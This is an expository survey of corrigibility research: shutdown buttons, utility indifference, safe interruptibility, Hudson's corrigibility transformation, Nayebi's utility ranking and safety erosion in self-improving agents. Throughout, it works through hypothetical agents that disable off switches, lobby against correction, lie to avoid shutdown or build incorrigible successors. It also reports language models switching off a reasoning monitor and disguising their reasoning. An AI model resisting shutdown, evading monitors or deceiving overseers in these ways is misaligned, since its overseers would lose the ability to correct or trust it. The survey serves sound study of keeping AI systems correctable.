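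The legal scholar Peter Salib draws a more hopeful conclusion from such difficulties. He argues that an AI may avoid self-improvement because it faces its own alignment problem. Suppose the agent with the off button expects a utility of 10 if it stays as it is. Building a more capable successor would give it 20 if the successor shared its goal, and nothing otherwise. The agent should build the successor only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the successor would share its goal.

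The strength of this restraint depends on what the agent stands to gain and lose. If the successor could be worth 100, a probability just above 10 per cent would be enough to justify building it. An agent that expects its principal to replace it soon also has less to lose. If its remaining future is worth only 1, it should build even the first successor at any probability above 5 per cent. The argument also gives a principal a reason to be cautious about research on trust between AI systems. Better verification could remove an agent's main reason not to build a successor, which would then be loyal to the agent's goal whether or not that goal was corrigible.

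### Checking an arbitrary agent

Nayebi proposes that every new agent inherit its parent's utilities unchanged. But an attacker could overwrite those utilities, and he proves that no program can determine, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will remain corrigible indefinitely.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a checker could always determine whether an agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables the off switch if the program finishes. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when the program finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

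For instance, the program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians do not know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this agent is safe. Nayebi extends the result to current proposals for overseeing AI, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

The theorem rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove that particular agents are safe. A self-improving agent could also restrict itself to successors it can verify. Similarly, the Gödel machine ignores every rewrite whose value it cannot decide, so it misses some good ones. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agents they build, so he limits the period the checker has to consider.

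If only the first $H$ steps matter, a checker can run the agent many times in simulation and count the failures. Nayebi concludes that random sampling can decide safety efficiently over such a horizon, even when noise is added to protect private data. But his proof has a gap. He defines an agent as safe if it has zero probability of a violation within $H$ steps, but his test accepts any agent whose estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. An agent that disables its switch in one run out of ten would normally pass.

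A stricter threshold would help, but sampling cannot establish a probability of exactly zero. Suppose an agent tosses a coin 40 times and disables its switch only after one particular sequence. It fails in about one run in a trillion, so a tester would almost certainly never see the failure.

Sampling can still bound the risk. About 3,000 independent runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand. This might satisfy a principal who deploys a fixed agent for a short time. A self-improving agent would need new tests after every substantial edit, and an agent that knew the horizon could behave well until it had passed. The simulation would also have to resemble real use closely enough for the agent to behave the same way in both.

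### What self-improving systems have kept and lost

Tests have replaced proofs in practical self-improving systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a fixed language model run commands and edit files. At each of 80 iterations, an agent from a growing archive studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring when choosing parents for later versions.

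The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first one. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and have a language model choose the best. The improvements also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5 per cent.

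On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of error, in which an agent repeatedly edits itself to fit limited evidence.

Zhang and colleagues test every new agent and admit it to the archive only if it can still edit code, which preserves that ability across generations. They have no similar test for accepting correction. If an agent solved fewer tasks because it stopped to ask for approval, the system would select it less often as a parent. Corrigibility could disappear this way without any agent having a reason to remove it.

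Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes to their code. The agents could not edit the archive or the procedure that selected parents, so these controls lay outside the part that was improving. Zhang and colleagues still warn that the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

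Other systems let the agent edit more. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit their own self-modification procedure. They could therefore edit any safeguard in that procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This search could disfavor agents with a safeguard that slows their descendants' improvement, even if the safeguard leaves their own scores unchanged.

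In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether self-improvement erodes safety. They mostly measured whether agents refuse harmful requests, which is different from accepting correction. An agent that refuses less may even be more obedient. The results still matter for corrigibility because refusal, like corrigibility, is a trait that developers train into a model and that later improvement may not reward.

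Shao and colleagues gave requests for harmful code to two agents after a period of self-improvement. The first agent had worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and recorded the strategies it learned, while its language model stayed the same. For the second, an automated search had spent 20 iterations improving the way the agent organised its work on programming problems. Shao and colleagues then tried to repair the damage to safety by adding a short instruction to each agent. The first was told to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the second was told to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

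| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

A reviewer who read only the code would probably have approved the new workflow. It generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful.

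Training on self-generated tasks also made models less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that learned to use a computer in this way stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Further safety training raised another model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

Agents that build their own tools can carry a mistake from one task into the next. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first extracted an ordinary archive file and then one that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight language models, agents acted unsafely in the second task in 56 to 76 per cent of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

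Safety declined gradually during self-training, but a change in memory could reduce it suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds and found its behaviour stable up to round 50. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, although nobody had edited its code or its goal.

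## Objectives that leave nothing to gain from resisting correction

A self-improving agent has a reason to delete any safety rule that reduces its reward. Designers can try to remove that reason by changing what the agent maximises, so that it loses nothing when the principal corrects it. They might compensate it for a shutdown, keep interruptions from distorting what it learns, or score its actions as though it had refused every correction.

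### Compensation for a press

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. An AI that expects to lose something in the explosion has a reason to take control of the detonator. Armstrong's remedy is to alter the AI's utility function $u$ so that it expects the same utility with or without the explosion. If $X$ is the event that sets off the explosives, the new utility of any world in which $X$ happens is

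$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Here $U(E_1)$ is the expected utility if $X$ happens and $U(E_0)$ is the expected utility if it does not, given the same history up to that point. The designers need access to $u$ but do not have to understand it.

The agent with the off button earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and its principal will press the button after the next reward with probability 0.2. At that point, staying on is worth 10 and being off is worth 0, so the correction adds 10 when the principal presses. From the present step, this is worth 9:

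$$\text{leave alone: } 1 + 0.8\times 9 + 0.2\times 9 = 10, \qquad \text{disable: } 0 + 9 = 9.$$

The agent leaves the button alone no matter how likely a press is. It has no reason to press the button itself either, since using an unrewarded step to do so would also be worth 9.

The compensation for being switched off has to match the reward the agent expects from staying on, so a fixed amount would not work for long. If the agent found a way to get 2 per step, staying on would be worth 20, and compensation of 10 would be too little. If its prospects fell to 0.5 per step, staying on would be worth only 5, and it would try to get itself switched off. A utility function can include the compensation as a term, but AIXI maximises a reward that it receives from outside, so its principal would have to work out how much reward AIXI expected and send that amount before cutting the power.

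### What compensation leaves unprotected

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to their model of shutdown, in which the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again. They combine the normal utility function $U_N$ with a function $U_S$ that rewards a proper shutdown:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{without a press}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{after a press,}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1].$$

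They prove that this agent shuts down after a press and will not give up any normal utility merely to make a press more or less likely. But they find two serious failures.

One problem concerns the machines and successors that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and a routine that halts the machines when the shutdown button is pressed would lower its expected $U_N$ from 10 to 9.99. Without the routine, a press leads to an accident worth −1,000 under $U_S$, compared with 0 for a safe halt. With the routine, the agent expects 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed. Without it, $f$ rises to $10+1{,}000=1{,}010$, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed and $-1{,}000+1{,}010=10$ if it is, and it leaves the routine out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in $U_N$ and however bad the accident, and the same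 reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

Armstrong had been more hopeful about self-improvement in 2010. He expected an AI with an indifferent utility function to replace it only with another indifferent one, unless something penalised indifference, such as another agent that threatened to blow up indifferent AIs, though he added that this was not automatically true. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, concludes that a self-modifying agent of this kind will not keep its shutdown function. Both could be right. An agent can preserve its indifference and still lose its ability to shut down, because the compensation means it loses no utility by doing so.

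The other failure arises because the agent chooses its first action as though nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, no press means heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. For the same reason, it would remove a device that pressed the button after heads. An agent that could not reach the button might commit to doing damage after tails so that people would press it.

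Armstrong's original version ties the indifference to an event such as a quantum measurement, which the agent can't arrange to coincide with bad news, as it could with a principal's decision. Arbital describes another possible repair, in which the agent gives a weight of 0.75 to its normal goal and 0.25 to shutdown, whatever the real probability of the shutdown button being pressed. This agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and behave as though the ticket now had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

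Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical button presses might solve the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, because it follows from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent.

### Holtman's correction terms

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that this problem arises partly because the 2015 agent's reward function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it. He puts the reward function inside the world, so the agent can predict what a version of itself with a different reward function would do.

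In one example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. If it does not interfere, people press a button after six steps, and every new petrol car then counts as −2. The agent can also build only nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. In simulations with these rewards uncorrected, it lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. Raising the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying, but at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

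Holtman's correction is a payment at the moment of the press:

$$f_c = V(\text{old rewards continue}) - V(\text{best response to the new rewards}).$$

With 19 steps left and a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to build petrol cars under the old rewards would be worth 173.0, and building electric cars under the new ones would be worth 86.5. The payment is the difference, also 86.5, which brings the agent's total after a press to 173.0. With this payment, the simulated agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power that Holtman compares in this factory. It built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards.

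The second term is calculated as if the agent's reward function were intact, so the agent now has a reason to keep it intact. If it damaged the part that applies after a press, so that it would go on building petrol cars, it would lose 173.0 by its original reward function and still receive only 86.5 in compensation, for a total of −86.5. But if it scrapped the tools for making electric cars, the best response to the new rewards would be to build nothing. The compensation would then be the full 173.0, so the agent would lose nothing by scrapping them. Holtman adds a further correction, $g_c$, because $f_c$ alone does not keep the agent corrigible in richer worlds, and proves that an agent with both is corrigible in a large set of universes.

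That set excludes hostile universes. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent new petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts to lobby. At some other levels of lobbying power, it lobbies even before it accepts. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent doesn't accept until the offer reaches just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that such a penalty could lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as meteorites, and that people could extort cars from it by threatening to alter the function. The agent would presumably also resist a principal who wanted to make a change that the button didn't allow for.

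Interfering with the button must also reduce the agent's ordinary reward. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it lowered car production in that step by 1 per cent, but interfered if doing so raised production by 1 per cent. The correction does not cancel this incentive to interfere, because the incentive is part of the ordinary reward.

An empowerment bonus can create an incentive to resist correction. For the agent with the off button in an open cell, which has 2.32 bits of empowerment, a bonus of 0.1 per bit raises the compensation due for a press from 10 to 12.32. If the designers leave the bonus out of the compensation, the agent disables the button once the risk of a single press exceeds about 48 per cent.

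Including it is still not enough if there is a risk of a press at every step. If that risk is 20 per cent, the agent's empowerment one step ahead is only 1.86 bits, so it loses part of its bonus even when nobody presses the button. By disabling the button, the agent gives up one step's reward of 1 but regains 0.46 bits at every later step, which is worthwhile if the bonus is above about 0.24 per bit. The designers could avoid this by calculating the bonus as if the button did not exist, but the agent would then pursue a deliberately inaccurate measure of its control.

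### Interruptions that leave learning undisturbed

Compensation requires somebody, or some formula, to estimate what the agent has lost. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, took a different approach to temporary interruptions. An operator who presses the button takes over the agent's choice of actions for a while, so that it stops moving, for instance, or steps back from a cliff. Formally, an interruption replaces the agent's policy $\pi$ with

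$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)=\theta_t I\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}+(1-\theta_t I)\,\pi.$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy the operator imposes, $I$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history and specifies when to interrupt, and $\theta_t$ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. The history records the forced actions as though the agent had chosen them.

The agent may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. In the paper's example, the discount factor is 0.5, and an agent can stay in one room and earn 0.9 per step or enter another and earn 1 per step from then on. Without interruptions, entering is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Now suppose people interrupt the agent half the time in the second room and never in the first, and the forced action earns nothing. Entering is then worth at most $1+0.5\times0.5+0.5=1.75$, so an agent that takes the interruptions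 into account stays in the first room.

A learning agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns a policy that would, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts it, gather rewards optimally if interruptions never occurred again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both move their estimate towards a target after each step:

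$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. If an operator forces a poor action in the second room, the estimated value of that action falls, but the estimated value of entering the room stays at 2. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including forced ones, so the agent learns to prefer the first room.

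Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other, and the result for Q-learning also requires that it try every action in every state infinitely often. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, classifies policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward, as not safely interruptible, like Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods are as easy to repair.

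The agent must also keep exploring, so an operator cannot interrupt it every time from the start. Because the cap $\theta_t$ has to rise slowly towards 1, some presses of the button have no effect early in training.

### AIXI, Self-AIXI and the forced action

AIXI also expects to take the best action at every later step, so forced actions in its history do not teach it to avoid the operator. Arbital argues that this makes standard AIXI interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong call it a poor candidate because it may never learn to act optimally, even when nobody interrupts it. Both claims can hold, since interruptions need not bias AIXI, but Orseau and Armstrong's definition of interruptibility also requires the agent to learn the task.

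Orseau and Armstrong prove that another ideal agent, devised by Tor Lattimore and Hutter in 2011, is safely interruptible in a weak sense after two small changes. The agent lists all deterministic computable environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a while. Its average shortfall against the best uninterrupted policy goes to zero, though it may still do badly at particular moments. In the proof, an interruption at step $t$ takes effect with probability $1-1/\log(t+1)$. If the logarithm is natural, the agent ignores about 14 per cent of interruptions at step one thousand and 7 per cent at step one million. Those failure rates may be acceptable during training, but not for an emergency stop.

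Self-AIXI seems to respond to interruption as Sarsa does, though this is an inference from its definition, not a published theorem. Self-AIXI values an action by $Q^\zeta_\xi$, on the assumption that it will later behave as the mixture policy $\zeta$ predicts, and it learns $\zeta$ from the actions in its history. If operators keep forcing the unrewarded action in the second room, $\zeta$ comes to predict that action there. Once the predicted probability reaches 0.9, entering the room is worth at most $1+0.5\times0.1+0.5=1.55$, so Self-AIXI stays in the first room and makes no more visits that could correct the prediction. Kim and Lee's random steps would occasionally return it to the second room, but operators would usually interrupt it again.

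A fix similar to the one for Sarsa might work for Self-AIXI. After an interruption, the designers could have the agent update $\zeta$ with the action it would have chosen. Its predictions would then describe how it behaves when nobody interferes, and the distortion should disappear if it explored enough. However, the agent would be consistently wrong about what it was going to do in the second room.

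A self-improving agent may fix such an error. Q-learning values the second room at 2, but interruptions limit the agent to at most 1.75 there, while an agent that stays in the first room gets 1.8. If the agent could compare learning rules by the reward they actually bring, it would gain by replacing Q-learning with Sarsa. Arbital makes the related objection that the proofs concern agents that do not reflect on or modify themselves, and that a general AI is unlikely to share the blindness that makes these agents easy to interrupt. An agent that understood its situation could work out what the button does without having to learn it from interruptions.

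An empowerment bonus does not necessarily give the agent a reason to resist interruption. If the agent estimates its control from the actions it performed, a forced step north still takes it north, so its five moves still have five different results and its empowerment remains 2.32 bits. If it instead uses the moves it intended, a visible 20 per cent chance of interruption lowers the estimate to 1.86 bits, which gives it a reason to avoid the operator. Under either method, permanent shutdown still lowers the agent's empowerment if the agent can foresee it.

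### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson starts with an agent that understands it can be corrected, then changes how it scores its options. In his example, an agent on a grid has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request before it reaches a target. A button elsewhere on the grid prevents such requests. If the agent can refuse a request, it walks straight to the target and refuses any request it gets. If the designers forbid refusal, it goes to the button first. If they offer a large enough reward for accepting, it keeps stepping back onto the tile until a request comes.

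His transformation turns almost any goal $G$ into a corrigible one in three steps:

1. Every action $a$ comes in two versions. With $a_0$, the agent refuses any update that arrives through a designated channel during the action, and with $a_1$ it accepts. Refusing costs nothing.
2. The agent becomes myopic. Its reward for either version is the long-run value, by the original goal, that the refusing version would have.
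3. The agent gets a small bonus $\delta$ for choosing the accepting version.

The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}(i=1),$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. When calculating $Q_G$, the agent assumes that it will go on pursuing the original goal.

In his experiments, reaching the target brings a reward of 32, the discount factor is 0.95, the tile causes a shutdown 90 per cent of the time, and $\delta$ is 8. If the direct route takes five steps and the detour nine, the four options have these values:

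| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Go straight to the target, accept | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Press the button first, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |

An agent that can refuse freely has no reason to take the detour, because it loses 4.6 by going to the button. It receives the value of refusing whether it accepts or refuses, so it loses nothing by accepting, and any positive bonus is enough to make it accept. The agent still takes the whole route into account, because the predicted value covers it, but it cares only about its score at the present step.

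The main theorem states that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is "basic", meaning that it does not value having any particular goal for its own sake. A guarantee that the goal would survive updates could not change the agent's choice, because the agent already scores its actions as if it will refuse updates. The theorem also states that, until the first request arrives, the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that has that goal and can refuse requests. This part requires an action to have the same consequences whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that the goal persists. The condition fails if, for example, people can read the agent's goal and help only agents they trust, though Hudson expects this to favour the corrigible agent.

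He also proves that the agent has no incentive to stop people from interrupting an action. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so nothing that happens during the action can affect the reward. This also removes the incentive to tamper with the goal to make a high score easier to get.

The protection covers only designated channels. A shutdown by any other route still lowers the predicted value, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. This helps keep strangers from shutting the agent down, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop a principal who tries to unplug it after the designated channel has failed. Hudson also notes that the agent is indifferent to blocking a designated channel if it loses no value by doing so, so the designers have to ensure that every way of blocking the channel loses it at least a little.

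### Shutdown tiles, fruit and impossible code

Hudson tested the transformation in two grid worlds and on language models. In the first grid world, the agent had to cross two shutdown tiles, one designated and one not, each of which could be disabled by a separate button. He compared five training set-ups, with 64 runs each. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89.1 per cent of runs, close to the 90 per cent of runs in which a signal would come. Agents from the other four set-ups did so in less than 10 per cent of runs. When designated shutdowns were impossible, the transformed agents always reached the target.

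Agents that could not refuse behaved much as the theory predicts. They pressed the button that disables the designated tile in 62.5 per cent of runs when both tiles were active, and in 79.7 per cent when only that tile was.

The other comparisons are less convincing. Agents that received 128 for accepting a shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the target, accepted only 9.4 per cent of the time, though accepting whenever they could would have maximised their reward. They had practised only refusing before the main training, and seem not to have learned this. The experiment therefore partly measures how easily agents learn each reward. That ease still matters to designers, and it favours the transformation, which rewards acceptance at every step.

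In the second grid world, agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit they picked. Picking unripe fruit under supervision had a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The table shows how often agents accepted an update over 32 training runs for each set-up.

| Training set-up | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 20% of tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1% | 5.1% |
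| Cannot refuse updates | 30.0% | 64.5% |
| Large reward for updates | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 97.7% | 95.0% |

When fruit was plentiful, agents that could not refuse an update avoided it by avoiding the supervised fruit that triggered it. They picked an average of only 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit, compared with 7.82 for standard agents. Agents with a large reward for updates did almost as well as transformed agents when fruit was plentiful, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit.

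Hudson gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. He told the models to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73.4 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 32.8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 100 per cent for GLM-5-Turbo. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the average fell to 1.0 per cent. The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent.

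This is weak evidence for the transformation. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The result shows that the models followed this instruction, not that a changed reward removed an incentive. Applying the transformation during training, as Hudson suggests, would be a much better test. The model would then also have to learn the value of refusing an update, so the designers would have to let it refuse at least some updates.

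### Control and successors under the transformation

An intrinsic drive for empowerment need not undermine the transformation if the designers make it part of the original goal. The predicted value is then calculated as if the agent refuses all designated updates, so a request does not threaten its control. But the original goal must be basic, so the measure of empowerment must exclude the agent's control over its own goal. Otherwise, accepting and refusing an update would lead to distinguishable outcomes, so a pending request could add as much as one bit of empowerment, and the agent might provoke requests to gain it.

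The order of construction matters too. Suppose the designers transform an agent and then add to its reward 0.1 for each bit of empowerment at the next step. In an open cell, accepting a 90 per cent risk of shutdown then lowers the agent's expected reward by about 0.21, so it refuses unless $\delta$ is larger than that. A drive that the agent picked up during training would cause the same problem, and the designers would not know how large to make $\delta$.

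Self-improvement is a more serious problem. The agent scores its options as if it will pursue the original goal in any case, so replacing its transformed goal with the original one doesn't change the scores. It is therefore indifferent to an edit that has no other effect on its score, and prefers one that also makes it more capable. Suppose it can install a program that pursues the original goal, refuses all updates and reaches the target in four steps instead of five. Installing the program scores 26.1 and carrying on without it scores 24.8, so the agent installs it. Likewise, the 2015 agent left the halting routine out of its machinery because keeping it brought a small loss under the normal goal.

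Hudson's recursive version deals with this by subtracting a penalty for actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. The penalty is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest possible action values. If values range from 0 to 32, a penalty of 33 ranks every such action below all others, so the faster program scores −6.9 before the bonus. The agent can also refuse updates to its successors, and its scores are calculated as if it does. It therefore loses nothing by building a successor that people can correct.

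Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and has the same guarantee about performance before the first request, except that performance is now measured by the goal with the penalty included. The penalty applies only to listed actions, so the agent takes an unlisted action for a gain of 0.01.

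## Ranking obedience above reward and limiting the agent's impact

Hudson's penalty deters an agent from building incorrigible successors in the listed ways because the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so. Designers can similarly rank obedience above the agent's whole task, so that no reward makes up for disobeying. They can also limit how much the agent may change the world, whatever its goal.

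### Five utilities and their weights

Nayebi proved that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment. He instead scores the agent on five separate utilities. The agent plays his single-round off-switch game, in which it disables the switch if it acts immediately. It can also send messages to the human.

| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 10 |
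| Access to the switch | 0 if the move does not change the chance that the switch works, down to −1 if it does | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the move leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task reward | Between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

The agent maximises the weighted sum. For the upper utilities to dominate, the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ have to decrease and satisfy three conditions:

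$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here $|c|$ is the smallest possible impact penalty above zero. If $B = 1$ and $|c| = 0.5$, the example weights satisfy the conditions, because $10 > 9.5$, $6 > 3.5$ and $5 > 4$.

Suppose the agent would get the full task reward of 1 by acting at once, but −1 by waiting to ask a human, who would refuse. Waiting and telling the truth scores $10+6-1=15$, while acting scores at most $-10-7+6+1=-10$, so the agent waits. Even if the agent also lied and had the largest possible impact, waiting would score −2, which is still higher than the −3 for acting truthfully with no impact and the switch somehow intact.

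Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero, and only then pursues the task. The proof does not require the human to be rational, but his result that the human also benefits assumes that the human is vigilant.

The weighted sum imitates a ranking imperfectly. Lying instead of telling the truth lowers the agent's score by 12, while disabling the switch lowers it by 7. An agent forced to choose between the two would therefore disable the switch, although access to it supposedly ranks higher. The three conditions do not mention $\alpha_2$. This is harmless in a single round because the agent can always wait and tell the truth. The sum also relies on the bound on task reward. If acting at once earned a task reward of 30, it would score 19 and beat waiting.

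Constant waiting can waste useful work. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always waits without explaining itself earns the human 1 on average, compared with 7/4 for one that sometimes acts alone. An assistant that waits and truthfully reports the type of code earns 2 on average, because the human can then run the code only when it helps. But someone has to read the report and answer before every action. If each answer takes as long as the action itself, the assistant does half as much work.

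### Errors and later rounds

Real designers would have to train a system to estimate the five utilities. Nayebi's second theorem limits the chance that the agent then acts without approval, lies or has a forbidden impact:

$$P(\text{failure})\le(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right).$$

The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the amounts by which the weights satisfy the three conditions. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the limit is 16 per cent if both errors are 0.01.

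The abstract describes $\varepsilon$ as a mean squared error, but the theorem holds only if $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ covers the largest error in any situation. Suppose the learned deference score is right in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and has the wrong sign in the last. Its mean squared error is only 0.0004, but the weighted total is off by 20 in that one situation, and the formula gives a meaningless "probability" of more than 250. The planning error is also measured by the true utilities, so the theorem assumes that training has already produced an agent that nearly maximises them. Nayebi describes what remains as an ordinary problem of data coverage and generalisation, but training data are likely to miss emergencies.

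The third theorem covers many rounds, and its conditions are much harder to meet. Each margin must exceed the most that the agent could gain or lose in all later rounds:

$$\Delta_j>\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 522 in the example, while the smallest margin is 0.5. Larger weights do not help because they raise both sides. Nayebi calculates that the highest workable discount factor is 1/3 in the best case, but he raises the fourth weight without raising the three that have to stay above it. Under all the conditions together, the limit is 1/11, so the agent has to be nearly myopic. For more patient agents he suggests capping the rewards, though a cap would shrink the margins too.

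The limit on patience reflects a real problem, not just a weakness of the proof, because a patient enough agent can gain by lying to avoid shutdown. A running agent earns 10 per round for deference, and by Nayebi's definition this score seems to fall to 0 once the agent is off. With a discount factor of 0.9, shutdown would therefore lose it 90 in later rounds. A lie lowers its score by 12, or by 17 if it also incurs the full impact penalty. Even with that penalty, the agent scores higher by lying if the truth would raise the chance of shutdown by more than about 19 percentage points. Designers could remove this incentive by continuing to award the deference score after a requested shutdown.

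The guarantees weaken quickly even for a nearly myopic agent. With a discount factor of 0.05, the bound for ten rounds multiplies the errors by about 540 billion. Nayebi also measures the humans' gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1, and bounds the chance that it passes 0.9 within 100 rounds at 99.6 per cent. The guarantee of net benefit holds only if every safe step brings the highest possible task reward and the error is zero.

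Successors inherit the five utilities because Nayebi defines the command for creating them that way. A self-improving agent could comply with this definition and still use another command to write a program for someone else to run. In the version of the paper published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for changing the agent's own utilities or weights, and states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

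### No finite bonus

Benavoli and colleagues explain why weights of this kind can fail over time. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 10 for complying with a shutdown instruction, and each task it could finish by evading the instruction is worth 1. It complies if nine tasks remain but evades if eleven do. Enough tasks will outweigh any bonus because ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number.

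An infinite bonus for complying also fails, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so a compliant agent could not tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, which gives each option a list of numbers and compares the second numbers only if the first are tied. Complying and finishing nothing, scored (1, 0), beats evading and finishing a thousand tasks, scored (0, 1000). Among compliant options, finishing two tasks, scored (1, 2), still beats finishing one, scored (1, 1).

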